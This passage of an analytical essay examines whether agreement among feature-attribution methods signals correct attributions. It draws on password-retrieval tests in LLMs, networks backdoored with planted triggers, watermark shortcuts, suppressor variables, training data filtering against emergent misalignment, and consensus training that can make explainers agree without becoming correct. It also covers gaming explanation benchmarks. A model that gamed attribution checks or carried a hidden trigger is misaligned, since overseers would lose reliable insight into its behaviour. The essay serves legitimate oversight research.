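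Much of the fall in hit ratio in longer prompts occurs because relevant tokens make up a smaller share of the text, although Zhang and colleagues conclude from it that attribution breaks down. About 75 tokens are relevant at every length, while the number of irrelevant ones grows from about 925 in a 1,000-token prompt to 3,925 in a 4,000-token prompt. AT2's hit ratio fell by more than two thirds, but it favoured relevant tokens slightly more at 4,000 tokens than at 1,000. The two gradient methods favoured relevant tokens only a little at 1,000 tokens, and most of that difference was gone at 4,000.

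A method can also rank tokens well and still have a low hit ratio. If each of the 75 relevant tokens scored 10 and each of the other 3,925 scored 1, the relevant ones would fill the first 75 places, but the hit ratio would be only 16%. An auditor who read the top five tokens would see only relevant ones. A high hit ratio can mislead too, because a method that gave its whole score to the opening instructions would get 100% even though the password scored nothing.

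Another of their experiments tests the rankings more directly, by deleting the lowest-scored tokens from long documents and checking whether a model can still answer questions about them. With half the tokens deleted, Qwen3-14B answered 79.6% of the questions correctly when they scored the tokens by gradient norm and 45.5% when they gave every token the same score. So the gradient norm can roughly distinguish useful text from useless text, even though it barely beats equal scores on the hit ratio. With 95% deleted, accuracy was only 10.1% with the gradient norm, compared with 36.2% with AT2.

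### How methods could agree on the wrong words

According to Zhang and colleagues, existing methods tended to place the misplaced score on common function words, such as "the", "is" and "of", and on the boundaries between sentences and paragraphs. This matters more for agreement than the hit ratios do. Suppose two methods each mark 50 of 1,000 tokens, and both lists include the same 30 full stops and function words from the irrelevant text. Their overlap is at least 0.6 and their kappa at least 0.58, near the top of Landis and Koch's "moderate" range, yet at most 40% of either list can be right.

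The evidence does not fully support this claim. The heatmap illustrating the pattern comes from AT2 alone, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much the methods agreed. Their result shows how methods could agree and be wrong, but not how often this happens.

The test also assumes that the irrelevant text has no influence on the answer. Zhang and colleagues infer this from the design rather than measuring it. The assumption is reasonable for the answer itself, since essays about islands and notebooks cannot supply a password. But the methods explain the probability of "Yin", which can depend on the surrounding text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites earlier work in which retrieval followed a U-shaped curve depending on a fact's position in the text. The irrelevant sentences before and after a message determine its position.

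Very small influences could greatly lower the hit ratio. Suppose deleting any one of the 3,925 irrelevant tokens changes the probability of "Yin" by 0.05 percentage points, for a total of about 196 points. If deleting either of two words in the message lowers the probability from 100% to zero, and no other relevant token matters, those two words contribute 200 points. Exact occlusion would then have a hit ratio of about 50%, even though all its scores would be correct.

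The deletion experiment gives the assumption some support. Under AT2, removing half the tokens instead of a tenth lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy only from 82.1% to 81.2%, so a large part of the text hardly affected the answers. The best check would be to delete irrelevant sentences one at a time and record the probability of "Yin". The gradient methods' low scores probably reflect real errors, but without that check nobody can say how much of the misplaced score is error.

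### Scoring tokens by changing attention

ABO (attention bias optimisation) came from a variation on the same test. Zhang and colleagues put three contradictory passwords in one prompt, and the model preferred whichever came first. When they artificially increased its attention to the second, that password's probability rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed.

ABO therefore gives each token i an adjustable number α_i, which it adds to the attention the token receives throughout the model. It looks for the numbers that minimise:

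−log(probability of the answer) + λ · Σ σ(α_i)

The first term rewards making the answer more likely. In the second term, σ maps each α_i to a value between 0 and 1, so the sum penalises extra attention, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A token's score is the extra attention it ends up with.

These scores are causal by construction, as Zhang and colleagues say, but they measure the effect of making the model attend to a token more than it did, which isn't the same as how much the model relied on that token. In the prompt with three passwords, ABO could give the second message a high score for "Vin" even though the model had answered "Yin". A token that already gets enough attention might score low.

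ABO nevertheless did best where the result didn't depend on the hit ratio. With 95% of the tokens deleted, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% of questions correctly under ABO, 15 points more than under AT2. When the researchers blanked out the tokens that each method identified as the source of toxic language, the average toxicity of the model's replies fell from 0.53 to 0.24 with ABO and to 0.28 with AT2. In the hidden-password test, even ABO assigned 58% of its score to irrelevant text at 1,000 tokens, and its results vary from run to run.

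### Planted triggers and watermarks

Researchers have been running such tests on images for longer. In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on networks that had been trained to give a chosen answer when an image contained a certain pattern, called a trigger. They measured the average distance between each attribution and a map with 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods were usually closer to this map than a simple edge detector was, but all except one were almost always further from it than a blank image.

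A map can lose to a blank image and still show the trigger clearly. If a trigger covers 2% of the picture, a blank map has an average distance of 0.02. A map that scores the trigger 1 and everything else 0.03 has an average distance of 0.029, so it loses.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of a shared error in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark helped predict the label. In the second, half of each had the watermark, which made it uninformative. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, fell from 0.92 to 0.79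 when the watermark became uninformative.

Five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, then explained all the networks. In pictures with a watermark, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance, whichever version of the data the network had been trained on. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether it had been a clue or useless in training accounted for only 2% to 3%. Even if all five methods highlighted the watermark, an auditor would have almost no information about whether the network had learned the shortcut.

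This seems to happen because the methods respond to conspicuous parts of the picture. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, the networks performed about as well as before. But SHAP and one other method now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, while two methods still gave it more, so the earlier agreement had depended partly on the encoding. The baseline could explain part of this change. If it is zero, it means black under the original encoding and white under the reversed one, and a bright watermark is far from black but close to white.

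The importance assigned to the watermark is not necessarily all error. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half the pictures carried one, so the unfamiliar pattern did affect their predictions. Clark and colleagues ran every network on each picture with and without the watermark, so they could have compared the change in output with the change in attribution to see how much of the importance score was justified. They instead related the scores to what the network should have learned.

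*AttributionLab* (2023) points out that planting a known link between features and labels doesn't guarantee that a network uses those features, and it builds synthetic networks as well as synthetic data. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) adds that when trigger words are inserted into a text, the correct importance is known only for those words.

### Features that help without predicting anything

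Suppressor variables show that all methods can agree on a score that is right by one standard and wrong by another. Suppose a model listens for a signal that is either +1 or −1. One microphone records the signal plus background hum, and a second records only the hum. The best model subtracts:

f = x₁ − x₂

If the signal is 1 and the hum is 3, the microphones read 4 and 3, and the model correctly outputs 1. Occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give the first microphone +4 and the second −3 when the baseline is zero. But the second microphone alone carries no information about the signal. It is a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the label that helps the model remove noise from another feature.

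In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By that definition, the −3 is an error. They derive formulas for a two-feature problem of this kind and show that gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, SHAP and two measures based on removing or shuffling features all assign importance to the suppressor when the noise in the two features is correlated. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. For example, if the second microphone picked up the hum at 40% of its strength, the model would have to multiply that microphone's reading by 2.5 to cancel the hum.

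The −3 accurately describes what the model used, since setting the second microphone to zero changes the output from 1 to 4. Someone who could play sounds into that microphone could control the model's answer, so an overseer worried about tampering needs the nonzero score. A doctor looking for a diseased region, however, needs a score of zero for an input that only cancels noise. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to cancel noise. Common methods may highlight both regions, and the doctor could mistake the healthy one for a diseased one.

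Suppressors also complicate audits for bias. A high score for age in a lending model could mean that the model penalises older applicants, or that it uses age to correct another column, such as years of employment, which grows with age. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that methods which credit suppressors can't tell these cases apart, and agreement among such methods doesn't help.

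Some methods give suppressors a score of zero. The simplest replaces each feature's weight with the feature's covariance with the model's output. This covariance is zero for the second microphone because the hum and the signal are unrelated. Gjølbye and colleagues extend the method to non-linear models by applying it to a local linear approximation, such as LIME's. They use covariance with the approximation's output instead of the true label, because covariance with the label would explain the task rather than the model.

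The definition behind these corrections can miss features that matter only in combination. If a label depends only on whether two features have the same sign, neither feature alone may be associated with it, though together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses a similar example to show that judging features one at a time is insufficient. But if we include features that are predictive only in combination, we must also include the hum microphone, since it predicts the signal when the other reading is known. Association with the label therefore can't separate suppressors from useful features without further assumptions about what causes what.

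### Agreement measured against accuracy

The closest thing to a direct test is from Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026). In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, they scored internal features of GPT-2 Small that a separate network had extracted from the model's activity. They trained small classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, then used three methods to explain the classifiers. To check accuracy, they strengthened each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

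| | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between methods | 1.00 | 0.42 to 0.80 |
| Correlation with the size of the measured effect | 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Correlation with its direction | −0.05 | −0.16 to −0.03 |

On the linear classifier, the methods agree perfectly because they reduce to the same formula, but they were no more accurate there than on the neural network, where they agreed less. In a second experiment, the researchers added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence, or deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, and tested whether the methods could identify the changed features. On the linear classifier, the methods again agreed perfectly, but they ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time for additions and 51% for deletions (chance would be 50% for both).

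Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement can't replace an intervention, and their data support that. The low correlations are weaker evidence that the attributions were wrong, because the methods explained the classifiers while the interventions measured GPT-2. A perfect explanation of a classifier that works differently from GPT-2 would also have scored badly. They also compare only whole methods and don't test whether the methods were more accurate on the inputs where they agreed more.

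*CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) came closer to that question, but with only one method. Schwab and Karlen trained several copies of an explainer on resampled data to predict the effect of masking parts of an image. On 100 test images of handwritten digits, the copies differed more on pixels whose importance they ranked wrongly. Even with five copies, this correlation was clearly stronger than for random uncertainty estimates, and it rose with more copies. This is good evidence that disagreement reveals sampling error, but disagreement can't reveal a bad choice of mask here, because the same masking supplied the answers treated as correct.

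Outside attribution, agreement often goes with correctness. *FORUM* (2026) studied models that locate a described object in a picture. Answers supported by one model were right 31% of the time, compared with 60% for two models and 85% for three. This was despite a correlation of 0.47 between errors by models from different families. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found a positive link between agreement and correctness in all twelve of its comparisons of language-model answers. So agreement can be useful even when the models' errors aren't fully independent.

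### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have related the agreement of different attribution methods on each input to their accuracy against a known answer. The reliability score in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, for instance, predicts whether another model's attribution will match, which is more agreement. The hidden-password test could supply the missing result with a few additions:

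1. Delete each sentence of every prompt in turn and measure the change in the answer's probability, so that the known answer rests on a measurement.
2. Have methods of different kinds each mark the same number of tokens.
3. Count how many methods marked each token, and report what share of the tokens marked by one, two or three methods lie in sentences that mattered.
4. Compare only prompts of the same length, because short prompts make both agreement and accuracy look better.
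5. Break the irrelevant text into shorter sentences, without changing its content, and repeat the test.

The third step would replace the invented figures in the earlier 4,000-token example (54%, 80% and 93%) with measured ones. If the share rises steeply with the number of methods that agree, as it did in *FORUM*, an overseer could use agreement to decide which tokens to check first. Much of this step needs no new attributions, since Zhang and colleagues have already computed the scores and would only have to compare the lists. The fifth step looks for the error that Zhang and colleagues describe. If adding full stops makes the methods agree more while their accuracy stays the same or falls, part of their agreement comes from a shared preference for sentence boundaries.

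## What happens when attributions become training targets

An attribution can be too inaccurate for an audit and still be useful in training. For example, Somani and Prasad's fused maps were rough outlines, but they helped a segmentation model find objects. Training also carries a risk that auditing doesn't, because it changes the model to improve a score, and the score can improve without any improvement in what it was meant to measure.

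### Penalising forbidden features

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) used attributions to stop a network from learning a shortcut. They added a small grey square to a random corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training pictures but 55% on the test pictures. Without the squares, the same kind of network scored 96% on test pictures.

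Their remedy was to add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ · Σ A_j · (∂g/∂x_j)² + weight decay

A_j is 1 for features a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the others. The function g is the sum of the log-probabilities of all possible answers, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and weight decay keeps the network's parameters small. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features because nobody knows how large the gradients of relevant ones should be. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits.

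This worked even though plain gradients are a poor attribution for many purposes, because the penalty only had to make the square less useful to the network. But a gradient describes the model at a single point, and it can be zero for features the model depends on. Suppose a developer penalizes gradients to stop the three-word filter from using "kill" or "murder". In a message with both words, each word's gradient is zero because the other is present, so the penalty is zero, although deleting both words lowers the score by 1.0.

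The penalised attribution is also a biased judge of whether training worked. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, applied the penalty to the digits and to photographs of skin lesions, then measured how much three methods focused on the forbidden region:

| | Digits, ordinary | Digits, penalised | Skin, ordinary | Skin, penalised |
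|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients (in the loss) | 23.1% | 0.0% | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 35.2% | 27.4% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| Test accuracy | 78.9% | 98.8% | 88.4% | 88.1% |

On the digits, the penalised network was as accurate as one trained without squares, so it can't have relied much on them. LIME's remaining 32% is therefore probably mostly error. The skin lesion result is harder to judge because the gradients' focus on the forbidden region halved, but LIME's barely changed and accuracy didn't improve. A developer who checked only the gradients would have concluded that the penalty had clearly worked.

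Attribution methods left out of the loss can also contradict each other. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised a third method's attributions to the forbidden region of the skin photographs, measured focus on that region fell from 35.2% to 5.4% under Grad-CAM but rose from 63.6% to 67.4% under LIME.

### A stronger penalty

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address the problem of measuring the gradient at one point. Their penalty takes the largest gradient it can find while the forbidden features vary around their actual values:

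penalty = λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ smaller than ε

The mask m marks the forbidden features, as A does above, and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, so only those features vary and only their gradients count. If ε is large enough, the penalty for the filter would also cover the point where "kill" and "murder" are both at 0.5. Both gradients are 0.5 there, so the dependence would now be penalized.

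If a penalty of this kind keeps the gradient for the forbidden features at or below δ within some range, moving those features a distance d inside that range can't change the output by more than δ · d. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser limit, but their proof wrongly assumes that a small gradient implies small curvature. The limit above doesn't need that assumption.

Finding the true maximum takes too much computation, so they tried three approximations: random sampling, a search for the worst change, and a calculation that can overestimate the maximum but never underestimate it. The table shows accuracy on the group of cases where each model did worst:

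| Dataset | No penalty | Original penalty | Best of the three new versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with grey squares | 22% | 85% | 95% |
| Film reviews with planted names | 0.1% | 65% | 83% |
| Skin lesions with coloured patches | 52% | 63% | 78% |
| Plant leaves | 53% | 65% | 82% |

The improvement is large, but the last column makes the new penalty look better than it is because it shows the best version for each dataset, and that version differs between datasets. The results on film reviews also varied widely between runs. The original penalty averaged only 92% accuracy on the digits here, compared with 98.8% for Friedrich and colleagues, so part of its disadvantage may come from the network or the settings.

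Masks still have to come from someone who knows about the shortcut, so an attribution that misses a shortcut can't supply the mask needed to remove it. When Ghitu and colleagues corrupted the masks, enlarging them did the most damage, because an enlarged mask also covers features the model should use. They advise prioritizing the quality of masks over their number. They also warn that when a model has several shortcuts, penalizing one may make it rely more on another.

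### Whether the labels did the teaching

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a model learned from the attribution labels, because any added penalty may help by keeping the model simpler. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) examined models that answer questions about pictures and were trained to be sensitive to the regions people consider relevant. Models trained on irrelevant or random regions also answered correctly, in one example without looking at the swimmer in the picture. The study's own penalty improved accuracy most when it covered only 1% of the training examples.

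Ghitu and colleagues found a similar problem in the older methods. On the digits, the accuracy of the original penalty hardly depended on how many pictures had masks, but it fell when they changed the amount of weight decay. They suspect that weight decay, which doesn't use the masks, may have produced most of the accuracy. The version of their own penalty that never underestimates the maximum is more convincing, because it needed no weight decay on this task and its accuracy collapsed only when none of the pictures had masks.

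A good control is to train on deliberately wrong attributions, with everything else unchanged. If accuracy rises just as much, the gain did not depend on the attributions being correct.

### Attributions as labels for self-explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used attributions to train language models to explain their own answers. After a model classified a text, they used occlusion to score each word by how much replacing it with a redaction marker changed the probability of the model's answer. The highest-scoring word became the label, and the models learned to express it in three styles. In the attribution style, a model names the word. In the redaction style, it rewrites the text with that word redacted. In the counterfactual style, it replaces the word so that the answer changes,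 for example by turning "I hate waking up early" into "I love waking up early". The models themselves generated the replacement words for the counterfactual labels.

To test an explanation, Doi and colleagues edited the text accordingly and checked whether the model's answer changed. The table gives the share of explanations that passed for Tulu-2 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on Sentiment140, a set of short social media posts:

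| Style | Before training | After training | The labels themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.140 | 0.255 | 0.304 |
| Redaction | 0.110 | 0.204 | 0.304 |
| Counterfactual | 0.303 | 0.595 | 0.435 |

Only about 30% of the labels pass in the first two styles (34% for the 7-billion-parameter model), but this is close to the highest rate possible on this task. The model chooses between "positive" and "negative", so its answer changes roughly when the probability of that answer falls below one half. The label is the word whose redaction lowers that probability most, so if redacting it doesn't change the answer, redacting any other single word won't either. About 70% of the posts therefore have no word that could pass, usually because several words support the same answer or the model is very confident. The trained model's score of 0.255 is about 84% of the achievable maximum, if the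 test posts resemble those used to check the labels.

The test for the first two styles uses the same redaction that produced the labels. The gain shows that the model learned to predict the effect of redacting a word, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the chosen word would matter under a different edit. Madsen and colleagues would also ask whether training had prepared the original model for the redaction marker, since only a line in the prompt explains it.

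The counterfactual style is a more independent test because it replaces the word instead of redacting it, and the trained model did better on it than the labels it was trained on. But the figures before and after training cover different sets of posts, because Doi and colleagues excluded explanations that broke the instructions. That left 1,072 of 5,000 explanations before training and 4,516 afterwards. If we count the excluded explanations as failures, the share that passed rose from 6.5% to 54%, though much of that gain would come from learning the format. The rise in the attribution style is easier to interpret, since at least 4,600 explanations were included both before and after training.

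Scores fell in three of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. The counterfactual score for the 13B model on sentence pairs fell from 0.243 to 0.192, and the attribution score for the 7B model on news topics fell from 0.248 to 0.199. In the second case, training also lowered the model's accuracy at identifying the topic from 75% to 53%, although Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy. Its explanations then had to describe a model that answered differently from the one used to produce the labels.

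As a control, they trained the models on the correct answers instead of explanations. This left the 13B model's attribution score on the posts at 0.141, almost the same as before training, so extra practice at the task can't explain the gain. They didn't test whether the model had learned about itself. The most common words in explanations that passed included "not", "good" and "hate", which a person could guess without knowing anything about the model. Training on labels from a different model would separate self-knowledge from knowledge of emotional words. CREDIT, the method of Zhou and colleagues, replaces word scores with training labels that record whether an answer depended on the supplied information.

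Labels can also go out of date during training. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or a hint into a question and rewarded the model for mentioning it only if it had changed the answer. On hints, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as high as 0.664. But they measured influence only once, before training. If a hint later stops influencing the model's answer, training still rewards the model for mentioning it. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels. Measuring influence again at every step would remove this problem but require more computation.

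### Attribution scores as a filter for training data

Attributions can also decide which parts of the training data a model learns from. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated questions. They used a model that others had fine-tuned on bad medical advice and scored each token of that advice:

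score = log-probability after fine-tuning − log-probability before

This is attribution in a different sense. It scores tokens in the training data instead of the input, and it measures how much fine-tuning raised each token's own probability. It doesn't measure how much the token contributed to the harmful behaviour. To test that, Masud and Parvez trained new, smaller models on the same advice but removed the loss on the top 40% of tokens. Those tokens stayed in the text, but the models no longer learned to produce them. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to eight non-medical questions, each asked 100 times:

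| Training | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Without a random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Without the top 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The random mask shows that removing an arbitrary 40% of the tokens isn't enough to prevent misalignment, but not that the highest-scoring tokens caused it. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so a token's score can't exceed its surprisal, which is minus its log-probability before fine-tuning. A token that the model already predicted well therefore can't score highly. Masking the top-scoring tokens removes those the model had most to learn from, so the masked models may behave well because they learned less from the bad advice.

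Some of the data fit this explanation. On bad advice that the Llama model hadn't seen, its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 12.5 after training with the top tokens masked and 6.3 after normal training. But on medical terms alone, perplexity was only slightly higher with the top tokens masked (5.4) than with the random mask (4.2), so the model had still learned much of the vocabulary.

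Masud and Parvez suggest that misalignment comes from overconfident language, because words such as "completely" and "safe" were common among the highest-scoring tokens. When compared with tokens of similar surprisal, these words were still overrepresented in Llama, but the pattern largely disappeared in Qwen. A much better control would mask equally surprising tokens with lower scores, which Masud and Parvez leave to future work. They also trained only one model per condition. But they calculated the scores once and didn't reward any model for changing them, so training couldn't make the scores look better than they were.

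### Training a model so that its explainers agree

Consensus training does reward a model for changing its scores. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, wanted data scientists to face fewer conflicting attributions, so they trained networks for both accuracy and agreement:

loss = (1 − λ) · prediction error − λ · correlation between two attributions

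The published formula adds the correlation, which would reward disagreement, but the paper's description and results imply that it should be subtracted. The correlation term is a weighted mix of ordinary and rank correlation. The experiments used plain gradients and integrated gradients on three tabular datasets.

On California Housing, the share of feature pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not included in the loss. For example, agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%. With λ at 0.5, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

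The choice of methods suggests that this happens partly because the networks become more linear. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path, and the simplest way to make that average match the gradient at the end of the path is to keep the gradient constant, as in a linear model. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the networks did become more linear as they increased λ. Linearity can't be the whole explanation, because strong weight decay made networks similarly linear without improving agreement.

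If a network has become simpler, its attributions may agree because they are now easier to get right. A bank choosing a new model might gladly give up a little accuracy for attributions it can get right more easily. But the agreement is evidence about the new network, so an overseer learns nothing from it about a model that is already deployed.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether the attributions had become uninformative. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often at least one random feature ranked in the top five. With consensus training, this happened less often or equally often for all six methods on two of the datasets, but more often for five of the six on California Housing. For SHAP, the share rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. Random guessing would produce about 98%, so the attributions were still informative. But the conclusion that consensus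 training did not corrupt the explanations is too strong for this dataset, where agreement had clearly improved. The networks may also have learned to use the random features a little, in which case SHAP's attributions to them would be correct. Shuffling those features and observing the output would show whether the networks use them.

### Why optimised agreement is weaker evidence

Agreement is evidence only if methods agree more often when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose two methods each name the most important word in 1,000 messages, and the first method is right in 600. The table compares the methods before consensus training with two possible results of it (all figures are invented):

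| | First method right | Agree when it is right | Agree when it is wrong | Overall agreement | Right if they agree | Right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 90% | 30% | 66% | 82% | 18% |
| After, with shared errors | 60% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 60% | 60% |
| After, with better attributions | 90% | 98% | 30% | 91% | 97% | 20% |

With shared errors, agreement is almost perfect but doesn't show whether a particular answer is right, and disagreement is no longer a useful warning. An overseer who sees only the overall agreement can't tell this result from a real improvement, and might even prefer it because its agreement is higher (98% versus 91%).

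The loss doesn't distinguish between these results either, because it has no term for whether the attributions are correct. Before training, nobody had selected the model for making its explainers agree, so their agreement had some other cause, plausibly that their attributions were correct. After training, the loss is enough to explain their agreement, whether or not the attributions are correct.

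This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. If very large gaps are common enough, optimizing the measure further can become useless or even harmful to the goal. In consensus training, the gap is agreement that doesn't come from correct attributions. It may be small for most ordinary networks but large for some that training can reach. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) likewise warns that a score validated on one set of systems may not be valid for later systems built to score well on it.

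### A held-out check

Agreement becomes informative again only if an overseer compares it with something that training did not optimise. The easiest option is an attribution method outside the loss. Schwarzschild and colleagues used several, and the table from Friedrich and colleagues shows how much such a method can reveal. But a method outside the loss, such as LIME, can share errors with the methods in it, so better agreement with LIME is only modest support.

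A better check is to intervene on the trained model itself:

1. Take new inputs and record the top feature from each method.
2. Separate the cases where the methods agree from those where they don't.
3. Change the first method's top feature in every case and measure the effect on the output.
4. Compare how often the feature mattered in the two groups, and repeat the comparison on a model trained without the agreement term.

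Agreement is still informative if features matter much more often when the methods agree than when they disagree, but if features matter equally often either way, agreement has become a by-product of the loss. Developers can also test this on cases with planted features, as long as they keep those cases out of the agreement term and confirm that the model uses the planted features.

The interventions should differ from any used in training. For Doi and colleagues, that could mean rewording a phrase instead of redacting a word. The results may be much weaker. When Cheah and colleagues trained a Llama model with inserted words, the correlation between influence and mention was 0.536 for new insertions of the same kind but only 0.178 for users' hints. Their Qwen model showed no comparable transfer.

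The edited inputs should also look like ordinary ones, because a model can treat text differently when many words are missing. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They greatly raised a model's scores on two common removal tests without changing its predictions or explanations on normal text.

Finally, a held-out check becomes less reliable the more it is used to choose between models. If a developer trains twenty models and keeps the one that does best on the check, that model's result will probably be too favourable. The developer then needs new inputs, and preferably a new kind of intervention, to evaluate the chosen model.
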